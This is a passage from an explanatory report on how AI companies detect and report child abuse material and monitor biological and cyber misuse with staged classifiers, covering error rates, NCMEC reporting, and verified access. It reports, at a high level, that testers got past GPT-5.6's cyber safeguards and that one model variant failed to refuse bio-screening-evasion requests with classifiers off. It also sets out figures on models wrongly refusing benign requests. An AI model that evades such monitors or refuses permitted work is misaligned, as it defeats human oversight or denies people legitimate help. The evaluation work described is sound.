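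Nearly all of OpenAI's reports to outside authorities seem to concern child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of this material for January to June 2026, about 700 a day, whereas the company made little more than two referrals a day to the police in the following quarter. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 for the same six months, about 83 a day. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* puts OpenAI's figure for the first half of 2025 at 75,000, so its reports rose by more than two-thirds in a year. Some of that rise could come from more users or better detection.

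### The duty to report

Federal law requires a US company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service to report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run this reporting line since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the REPORT Act of 2024 extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, meaning contacting a child over the internet to commit a sexual offence.

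The statute does not require companies to search for such material. They scan voluntarily but must report any material they become aware of, and a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so risks a fine. There is no similar fine for reporting too much. By contrast, when a user seems to be planning violence, OpenAI decides under its own policy whether to call the police.

### Known images and new ones

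Most of Anthropic's reports begin with an image that someone has already identified. Software turns each upload into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. By the end of 2025 they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

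The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so anyone could defeat it by cropping a picture. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, mentions PDQ, a method from Meta that reduces an image to 256 bits. The software then counts how many of those bits differ from those of a known image. Like a classifier, hash matching has a threshold, which here is the number of differences a company allows. If it allows only a few, it can be fairly sure of its matches. If it allows more, it will catch heavily altered copies, but also unrelated pictures that happen to have similar hashes.

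A classifier estimates how likely an image is to show abuse, even if nobody has catalogued that image. Companies need classifiers because a newly made photograph or an AI-generated picture matches no existing hash, as ROOST, a maker of free safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). A strict hash match relies on a judgement that analysts have already checked three times, but a classifier's flag is a guess about a picture no analyst has seen, so someone should look at the picture before the company reports the user.

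Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching and 2,018 (13%) from a classifier. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming or a child in imminent danger, and the published categories do not account for the remaining 254. These counts leave out any flags that staff dismissed, so the classifier may well have caused more than 13% of the review work.

Classifiers are less certain than hash matching, but they can find more urgent cases. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. Someone who uploads one of them has probably committed a crime, but the abuse in the picture may have ended long ago. A new image may show ongoing abuse. A company that relied only on strict hash matches would raise few false alarms but miss many of the children still in danger.

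OpenAI uses both methods. Its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes comparing uploads with hashes from its own staff and from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and running Thorn's classifier to find new material. People review a case only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI's stated policy was to report every upload of CSAM and every request for it, and to ban the account immediately. Since November 2026, some users who look for such material get a warning first. If abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a second report for priority handling. OpenAI also bans users who try to get ChatGPT to write sexual fiction about children, but reports them only if apparent CSAM is involved.

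### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier for CSAM images, free to organisations it approves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI tested it on images users had uploaded. The company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

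The comparison also limits how accurate the older tool's flags can have been. Suppose it flagged 1,000 images. The new classifier would flag 520, and even if all of those showed abuse, the older tool would have found only about 520 abusive images too. At least 480 or so of its flags were therefore false, and the number could be much higher. If only 100 of the 1,000 images were abusive, 900 of the older tool's flags were false, and the new classifier would still produce 420 false flags.

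Three early partners also tested the classifier, each using a different measure. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The share confirmed across all flags would presumably be lower. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The others were not necessarily false alarms, since several flags may concern the same account. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. A classifier could achieve this recall while also flagging many harmless cartoons.

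#### Precision in a test and on live traffic

Along with the classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and tested and where it is weak. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. The card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

Much of the difference comes from the base rate, as with the detectors of hijacked AI agents in the first section. Hash matching increases the difference because checking for known images first removes most of the abusive ones, and the classifier then has to find the few that remain among just as many harmless pictures as before.

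In a hypothetical example, a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. A service receives a million images, of which 100 are abusive, and 86 of those are already on a hash list.

| What the classifier examines | Abusive images | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of 20,000 images | 10,000 | 8,500 | 1 | 99.99% |
| All million uploads | 100 | 85 | 100 | 46% |
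| Uploads left after hash matching | 14 | 12 | 100 | 11% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but in the last, reviewers see about eight false flags for every true one. Harmless uploads may also be harder to classify than harmless test images. People send chatbots family beach photos and pictures of a child's rash, and if the test set contains few of these, precision in live use will be even lower.

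This is one reason for a company to decide how it will review flags before it turns on a classifier. OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

#### Which children it misses

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST notes that the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children.

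If no classifier flags a new image, it may never reach an analyst, in which case nobody adds its hash to the list and later copies go unnoticed too. Better training data might reduce these misses without the extra false flags that a lower threshold brings, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data.

The makers of rival classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether those classifiers do better. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, whose software OpenAI chose as a launch partner, but the praise seems fair because a company that publishes nothing avoids this sort of criticism.

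### Sorting 21 million reports

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or more than 58,000 a day, and all but about 170,000 came from companies. It identified just over 53,000 of the reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Companies had marked some of these as urgent, and NCMEC found others through internal alerts or by reading the chats and looking at the files.

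The reports contained 61.8 million files, but fewer than half of the images and only 28% of the videos were unique. When analysts see a file for the first time, they label it with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and details such as violence. NCMEC's software then recognises later copies by their hashes, so staff can concentrate on new material. In 2025 NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files, an average of 40,000 a day.

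NCMEC also classes 18.8 million reports as giving the police enough to act on and 4.5 million as "informational", meaning that they either contain too little information or concern a viral image that many people have reported. The two counts add up to more than the number of reports received, so some reports presumably appear in both.

More than one in ten of the companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC makes such reports available to federal law enforcement but cannot send them to a local force. It names 12 companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports. At least four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI.

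The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, a press release based on a letter from NCMEC, states that more than 90% of X.AI's 135,000 reports were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC met X.AI's staff and eventually took the matter to X Corp., X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information, including locations, so it must have been able to supply these details from the start. In Finland, infected app users could not warn anyone because nobody had sent them a code. Both failures occurred between detection and the people who could act, so better detection would not have prevented them.

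### A million reports from Amazon

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and by its own account none of those it sent concerned an AI-generated image. The newspaper had presented the increase as a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. When something appeared to match known CSAM, the company removed it and sent a report with the "Generative AI" box ticked. Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed companies about this form, explains that they also tick the box for other things, such as AI-generated images, written requests for them, and known CSAM that a user uploads with a prompt. The public did not learn what Amazon meant by ticking the box until a Bloomberg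 investigation in January 2026.

Amazon sent 1,098,047 of these reports in 2025. According to its transparency report, people at the company later reviewed them and confirmed only 4,376. Precision was therefore 0.4%, or about 250 false reports for each true one, which is worse than the 0.9% of the invented misuse monitor in the first section. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, about 5% of all those the CyberTipline received that year.

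These reports came from hash matching, supposedly the more certain method. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, and that it had scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the false positive rate was at most about one item in 1,800. That rate would be acceptable for many purposes, but it is too high for material this rare.

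Amazon Photos, the company's photo storage service, did much better with the same basic technique. It also compares uploads with known hashes, but people verify the matches. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts.

Even the true reports from the training data were of no use to the police at first. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its hash. The images came from the public web, so Amazon had no user to name, but a web address would have let NCMEC ask the site to take the image down. Amazon did not supply the addresses it had until after its review. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it first heard about the false positives in January 2026.

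The episode probably wasted less of investigators' time than one would expect from the numbers, because nobody can investigate a report with no file, place or name. It did more harm to public understanding. A press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim of an alarming rise in AI-generated material and cited the Times article.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the 1.5 million AI-related reports of 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them. The largest of the other groups were:

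| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| A user applied AI to an existing CSAM file, with no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to create AI-generated CSAM | over 30,000 |
| A company found CSAM in training data | over 12,000 |
| A user generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |

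The last group, which most readers of the Times article would have had in mind, makes up about 0.5% of the total. But the companies' labels greatly undercount AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

### On an investigator's desk

NCMEC sends most reports abroad, because 77% of those it received in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States. It traced about 1.9 million to a particular US state. Many of these go to the 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are regional police networks. If all 1.9 million were split evenly among them, each task force would receive about 31,000 reports a year, or 85 a day.

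An investigator often starts with the internet address in the report and asks the internet provider which customer was using it at the time. If several customers shared the address, the investigator also needs the port number to tell their connections apart, and without it the report may not lead to a suspect. Discord, a chat platform, began including port numbers in its reports only after the Senate committee wrote to it in April 2026.

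Pfefferkorn and other Stanford researchers reported in a 2024 study of the CyberTipline that officers had more reports than they could investigate and could not easily tell which ones mattered most. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single abuse image, but only one would lead to someone who was abusing a child at home. The researchers also found that if a company did not indicate that an employee had viewed a file, NCMEC could not open it, and the police might need a warrant to do so. A company that skips human review can therefore leave investigators with extra legal work as well as more false reports.

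More recent complaints are similar. Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* quotes a task force officer who found the volume "pretty overwhelming" and the quality too poor for serious action. Some tips from Meta's platforms describe nothing criminal. Others suggest that a crime took place, but the crucial image or text is missing or blacked out.

NCMEC's letter to the Senate lists similar faults at other companies. TikTok and Discord routinely reported material that had nothing to do with child exploitation. Police judged over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on to be unusable, though the share among all Snapchat reports could be lower, since officers may be more likely to send feedback about a bad report. Grindr, a dating app, included location information in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025, and omitted it even from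 some reports it had marked as high priority.

This is good evidence of overload but not much evidence of alert fatigue. An officer with alert fatigue might overlook a good report, whereas these officers say they cannot act on many of the reports they do read. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers pay less attention as tips accumulate. OpenAI now offers child-safety units software for reading long chat logs and building timelines. This should speed up cases officers have already opened, but it cannot supply an address that the reporting company left out.

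### Why companies send so much

A company that acts only in its own interest will report a case if

chance that the case is real × company's loss from failing to report it > company's cost of sending the report

Suppose that a missed case would cost the company $100,000 in fines and bad publicity, and that an automated report costs it ten cents. The company will then report anything with at least a one in a million chance of being real. Suppose also that an investigator's check costs $50 and that catching a real case is worth $100,000 to the public. On these invented figures, a report is worth checking only if it has at least a one in 2,000 chance of being real. The company's threshold is 500 times too low because somebody else pays for the checking. The true cost of a check is higher than $50 when officers are overloaded, because every false report they open delays a real one.

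Companies have better reasons than self-interest to defend a low reporting threshold. Missing a child who is being abused is far worse than wasting a police officer's time. A company also sees only what happens on its own service, while NCMEC can connect reports from several. And if the Stanford researchers are right that two reports can look identical until someone investigates, a company's reviewers cannot reliably tell which one matters.

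I think this justifies sending many reports, but not reports with so little information. Extra detail helps an officer choose between cases, and including it takes little effort when the company already has it. A company that sends many reports can still miss the most serious cases. Meta sent nearly 11 million in 2025, and NCMEC still found 11 occasions on which Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

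Public pressure has had some effect. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies, and by August NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists the changes. X.AI now sends names, email addresses and, where relevant, the prompts that a user typed. TikTok sends much less irrelevant material. Amazon has people confirm each match from the public web before it files a report, and it includes the file and its source. The committee credits Grassley, although NCMEC had already noticed improvements at Amazon, Grindr and X.AI early in the year. The committee does not say how many more reports the police can now use.

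Amazon's change moves the first human check from the authorities back to the company, so if a reviewer there wrongly dismisses a match, NCMEC never learns of it. The reviewers confirmed only one in 250 of the matches from 2025. They were therefore looking for something even rarer than the targets in the airport baggage experiment, where people missed 30%. If Amazon's reviewers missed the same share, about 1,900 of the reports the company retracted were real.

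## Staged classifiers for biological and cyber misuse

Amazon dealt with its false matches by adding a human check. To detect misuse related to biological weapons and hacking, AI companies usually add a second automated stage before any person sees a flagged conversation. The first stage uses little enough compute to run on all traffic and only picks out conversations that deserve a closer look. A slower model that uses more compute then examines those, and people see only a fraction of what remains.

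### From topic check to account review

In July 2025, OpenAI described such a design in the system card (a document about a new model's tests and safeguards) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use other tools. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but added the safeguards as a precaution.

The first tier was a fast classifier that checked only whether a text was about biology. A homework question about cell division would go on to the second tier, and so would a request for help with a dangerous virus. The second tier was a reasoning model that compared the text with a list of biological threats. The list had three main categories:

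- Weaponisation: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual use: practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, which could serve vaccine research as well as a weapon.
- Low-risk dual use: general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The first tier ran on all the agent's traffic, and the second ran only on what the first passed on. The system checked the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. Separately, automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, looked for users to ban. In extreme cases OpenAI might also notify the police.

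The company has since extended the design to hacking and added more stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the following:

| Stage | What it examines | What it can do | Does a person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own safety training | every request | refuse | no |
| Activation classifiers | patterns inside the model as it writes, in higher-risk uses | pause the answer while a separate check clears or blocks it | no |
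| Topic classifiers | every conversation | pass it to the next stage | no |
| Safety reasoner | what any topic classifier passes on | block the answer | no |
| Account review | accounts that cross a risk threshold | restrict, suspend or ban | in certain cases |

The topic classifiers are the only part of the system that does no more than flag. Human reviewers come last and judge accounts rather than single answers. By the time they open a case, software has already blocked the dangerous answers or let them through. A review backlog therefore does not delay blocking, but it gives a user more time to keep trying.

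A delay of several days before a ban may be tolerable for biology, because OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over weeks or months. There is much less time to stop a hacker. In OpenAI's own tests, with experts supervising only for safety, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and write a working attack, and it attacked an operating system within 12 hours. A reviewer who reached such a case the next day could easily be too late, so stopping hackers depends almost entirely on the automated stages.

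#### Why the cheap stage comes first

The computing cost of a two-stage system is

cost per message = cost of the first stage + share passed on × cost of the second stage

Suppose that 1% of messages to ChatGPT agent were about biology. In OpenAI's test, the topic classifier found 96.0% of biology-related content, and 73.7% of what it passed on was about biology. At those rates, it would pass about 1.3% of all messages to the reasoning model. If the classifier uses 1 unit of compute per message and the reasoning model uses 100, the two stages together would average 2.3 units per message, compared with 100 for running the reasoning model on every message.

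The first stage needs high recall more than high precision because no later stage checks what it drops. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted that about a quarter of the content flagged would be about something else. From GPT-5.6 onwards, several topic classifiers run in parallel, and a conversation goes to the safety reasoner if any of them flags it. This raises recall further but gives the safety reasoner more to review.

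Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar cascade. The company's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of production traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. In the new system, a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens every exchange. The model has already computed those activations, so reading them takes almost no extra computing power. A larger classifier examines only the exchanges that look suspicious, reading the user's message and the model's answer together. Anthropic found that the complete system needed one-fortieth of the computing power required to run a full classifier on every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

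Dangerous requests are so rare that the 0.05% refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. At 10 million conversations a day, counting one exchange per conversation, the classifier would refuse about 5,000 requests, down from 38,000 with the earlier system. If people had to review each refusal for ten minutes, the company would need about 140 reviewers. It needs none for this purpose because the classifier blocks answers automatically.

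### A second stage at the invented company

The invented company in the first section had 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor sent reviewers 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose it adds a second automated stage with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. This stage passes on 81 of the 90 true flags and about 200 of the false ones. The table compares this with the stricter threshold that the company considered earlier:

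| | One stage | One stage, stricter threshold | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags a day | 90 | 70 | 81 |
| False flags a day | about 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% | 29% |
| Reviewers needed | 280 | 30 | 8 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 30 | 19 |

The second stage does better than the stricter threshold on every line. But it lowers overall recall from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so the automated stages miss 19 harmful conversations a day instead of 10.

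The company could catch some of these missed conversations by loosening the first stage, since the second now filters out most of the false flags. With a first-stage recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%, about 88 true and 2,000 false flags would reach human reviewers. That would take 58 reviewers, still far fewer than 280. The two stages together would miss 12 harmful conversations, nearly as few as the original monitor.

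Reviewers may also do better work on a shorter queue with a higher share of true flags, as people did in the baggage experiment described earlier. If they missed 30% of the 90 true flags in the original queue, as people did with rare targets in that experiment, they would find 63. With a second stage, they would need to find only 78% of the remaining 81 to match that, and if they missed 7%, as people did with common targets, they would find 75. The company would then catch more harmful conversations with eight reviewers than with 280, even though its software caught fewer. Nobody seems to have tested this on misuse flags. If reviewers already missed few cases in the long queue, they would have little room to make up for the nine true flags a day that the second stage loses.

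Random checks can find some of those nine losses. The second stage dismisses about 9,800 flags a day, of which nine are real, so a reviewer who checked 100 dismissed flags at random each day would find a real case about every 11 days. Random checks are impractical for the conversations that the first stage never flagged, because only ten of nearly 10 million are real cases, and a reviewer checking 100 a day would take about 27 years to find one. To measure the first stage, the company has to plant harmful test cases or learn from incidents and outside reports.

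### What the published error rates measure

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published both recall and precision:

| Stage | What it had to recognise | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | weaponisation or high-risk dual-use content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recalls, about 80%, is not a sound estimate of the share of dangerous content the system caught. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on examples resembling everyday traffic, and the monitor on deliberately difficult ones, including cases an earlier version had missed. The monitor would presumably do better on easier examples. The topic classifier's 96% covers all biology, and its recall may have been higher or lower for dangerous biology.

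The precision of 64.7% also depends on how many of the test examples were harmful. If half were, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones, and if one in five was, about 11%. Both rates are far above the 2% assumed for the invented second stage, though the test used borderline examples chosen to be hard. OpenAI states that it favoured recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

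Later figures for GPT-5.6, from 2026, cover recall only. OpenAI measured the whole system on a new set of difficult cases, some from real traffic, some from its own investigations and some synthetic:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on users' prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Recall on the model's answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall recall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The system missed about one in 20 of the biology cases and nearly one in five of the cyber cases. The test sets have changed too much to show whether the monitor has improved since ChatGPT agent. Without a false positive rate, readers also can't work out how many harmless conversations the system blocks for each dangerous one.

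These results are weak evidence of how well the system would stop a determined attacker, who would look for the cases it misses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each weakness the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more. The institute had information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker would lack.

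An outside test comes closer to measuring a false positive rate. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent requests to models with their safeguards on and counted how many the models refused. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 1% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and 4.7%, respectively.

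Suppose that users send 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. At these rates, the two models would refuse:

| | Dangerous requests refused | Benign requests refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66 | about 1,000 | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | about 4,700 | 1.7% |

Astra stops 17 more dangerous requests and refuses about 3,700 more benign ones, or more than 200 for each additional dangerous request it stops. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous requests might contribute to an epidemic and a refusal only delays a student by ten minutes, but it would not be if each refusal led to a ban.

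Higher recall does not always have to cost this much. OpenAI's own tests of the models' training, without the monitors, show much larger changes in the rate of wrongly refused biology requests:

| Model | Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | Benign requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 2.2% |

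Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, wrongful refusals fell by nearly three-quarters while safety hardly changed. Unlike changing the threshold, better training can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other much.

### When two stages make the same mistake

The invented company's 81% came from multiplying two recalls. Strictly, the rule is

overall recall = recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on the harmful cases that the first stage passes on

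The second stage might do better or worse on those cases than on harmful conversations in general. If both stages would miss the same ten conversations, the second flags all 90 that it receives, and overall recall stays at 90%. If each stage would miss a different ten, overall recall falls to 80%.

Mistakes that both stages make about harmless conversations do more damage to this kind of system. A murder scene or a virology protocol that looks dangerous to the first stage will probably look dangerous to the second. Suppose the second stage wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless conversations but 10% of the harmless ones that the first stage has flagged. Then 1,000 false flags a day reach reviewers instead of 200, precision drops from 29% to 7.5%, and the company needs 30 reviewers instead of eight. Testing the second stage only on ordinary traffic would not reveal this problem.

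When any one safeguard can stop an answer by itself, the danger is instead that the safeguards miss the same requests. If a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests and a separate monitor would block 90 of the same 100, about one gets past both if their errors are independent, but ten do if they fail on the same requests. OpenAI trains the model's own biological safety separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

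The GPT-5.6 figures suggest how strongly errors can coincide. Overall recall is higher than recall on prompts or on answers alone, so it presumably counts a case as caught if the system flags either. Assuming that all three figures come from the same cases, it is possible to compare the actual misses with what independent errors would produce:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, if errors were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
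| Actually missed | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Missed, if errors coincided as far as possible | 10.3% | 20.2% |

In both biology and cybersecurity, the system missed about four times as many cases as simple multiplication would predict. For cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer added less than one percentage point of recall. The same safety reasoner classifies both, so when it misclassifies a request, it will often misclassify the answer too. A second check by a different model, trained on different data, would probably add more.

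A working safeguard can also keep tests from revealing a broken one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards switched on. With the separate classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under similar conditions. Variants with all the production safeguards refused every time. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have missed the problem, and OpenAI would have released a model with one working safeguard while believing it had two. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request even without the classifiers.

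The threshold error in the NHS app also went unnoticed by users, but the missing warnings had an effect from the first day. A fault in one of several safeguards may have no visible effect until another fails, so a company needs to test each safeguard with the others turned off.

### From flagged messages to flagged accounts

OpenAI bases account restrictions partly on repeated behaviour, such as a series of attempts to get usable biological help that its policy forbids. Looking at a whole account can correct many of the errors in single flags. Suppose a company reviews every account with at least three flags. A user who sends five dangerous requests, each with an 80% chance of a flag, has a 94% chance of being reviewed. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 harmless messages, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag, has about a one in 6,500 chance of being reviewed.

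This works much less well for a virologist. If the system wrongly flags 5% of her messages, close to the rate in SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra, she has an 88% chance of at least three flags after 100 messages. A rule that almost never sends the average user to review would send nearly nine in ten such virologists there. The calculation assumes that flags are independent, but in practice they would cluster around particular projects, so some virologists would get dozens and others none.

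OpenAI has several responses short of a ban. It can monitor the account more closely, block a wider range of answers, withdraw the most advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or ask the user to apply for verified access. For accounts considered higher risk, GPT-6 Astra itself can refuse most dual-use cyber requests that it would normally accept. These milder steps are like the "amber" notices that researchers proposed for exposure notification. A wrongly suspected user loses some answers but keeps the account.

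When a business builds its own product on OpenAI's models, a single account may carry the messages of thousands of people. Even a low false positive rate would push such an account over almost any fixed number of flags, and a ban would cut off every user. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an optional identifier to each end user's messages, so that it can act against one person instead of the whole product.

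The system cards do not give error rates for account review, so the decisions that can lead to someone losing their account have no published figures comparable to those for blocking single answers.

### Biologists and security workers

Many of the blocks that frustrate scientists occur when the classifier has labelled the content correctly. OpenAI's monitor restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or improving a method for growing a toxin, and people doing legitimate medical research may need that help. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its high-risk dual-use category could include work on vaccines and treatments. A block on a vaccine researcher's question would count as correct in the company's tests because the content belongs to a restricted category.

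Published precision can therefore overstate the share of affected users who mean harm. As with the "benign triggers" in security centres, the missing information is about the researcher and her laboratory rather than the text.

The same problem is worse for security workers. Network defenders often need a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack that shows whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's evaluation and 7.4% of the red-teaming tasks, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

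OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. The checks look for unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by the user, and they could interrupt tasks that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

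Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, advisers on cyber risk advised it to keep many kinds of authorised research open to everyone. Users would have to work on their own systems, open-source software or a laboratory set-up, and the results would have to be defensive, such as a patch or a way to detect an attack. The advisers thought some advanced defensive work was too sensitive for general release but important for verified specialists. The first group is difficult to monitor because a monitor usually cannot check whether users have the permission they claim.

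### Verified access

A verified-access scheme checks users in advance, so the monitor does not have to infer their purpose from each message. OpenAI runs one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Trusted Access for Biology Research admits organisations after checks on the institution and its intended use. Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak access, accepts applications from organisations and from individuals who verify their identity.

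The effect on legitimate work is large. OpenAI compared the standard safeguards with Daybreak Blue, a level of access for defenders:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The model could clearly do nearly all the exploit tasks, so the standard safeguards must account for almost all the failures. Verified users still face limits. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. Monitoring also continues, and the highest-risk kinds of help remain forbidden.

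Verifying users changes the base rate of malicious requests, and therefore how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose that one in 100 anonymous people who ask for an exploit is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 verified defenders, and that a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. A flag is then correct about 14% of the time for anonymous users and about 0.16% of the time for verified ones. It would make sense to block the anonymous user's request and let the verified user continue unless further evidence appeared.

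Checking a researcher's credentials can also save staff time. If 5% of her messages trigger a false flag and each flag takes ten minutes to review, staff spend an average of half a minute per message. A two-hour credential check would take as long as reviewing the flags from 240 messages. The check also spares her interruptions that she would still face if staff reviewed each flag quickly.

Such schemes make a trusted account more valuable to a thief. OpenAI plans for risks including stolen accounts and use outside the approved purpose. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue; otherwise they get only standard access. Vetting also cannot rule out that an employee of a respectable organisation will turn to crime, which is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users even if most of the flags on their accounts are false.

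Some legitimate users will be unable to get expanded access. The biology scheme is for organisations, so an independent researcher or a student without a sponsoring laboratory must work within the standard limits. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk, where honest defenders may need help as much as anyone. A false positive rate measured on verified users would exclude these people, and many of them may stop asking.

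Applicants may also have to wait. At GPT-6 Astra's launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access in phases. A defender waiting for approval is in much the same position as the Finnish app users who waited for their codes, except that attackers may be looking for the same flaw as the defender.

Companies now also build specialised models for vetted users. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a November 2026 announcement from OpenAI, says the company trained this model to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers, and directs interested users to Daybreak. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to vetted partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of that model's system card, describes how Anthropic combined this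 restriction with probes that monitor for cyber misuse. When only vetted partners can use a model, reviewers have far fewer conversations to monitor and can ask the partner what a suspicious conversation was for.

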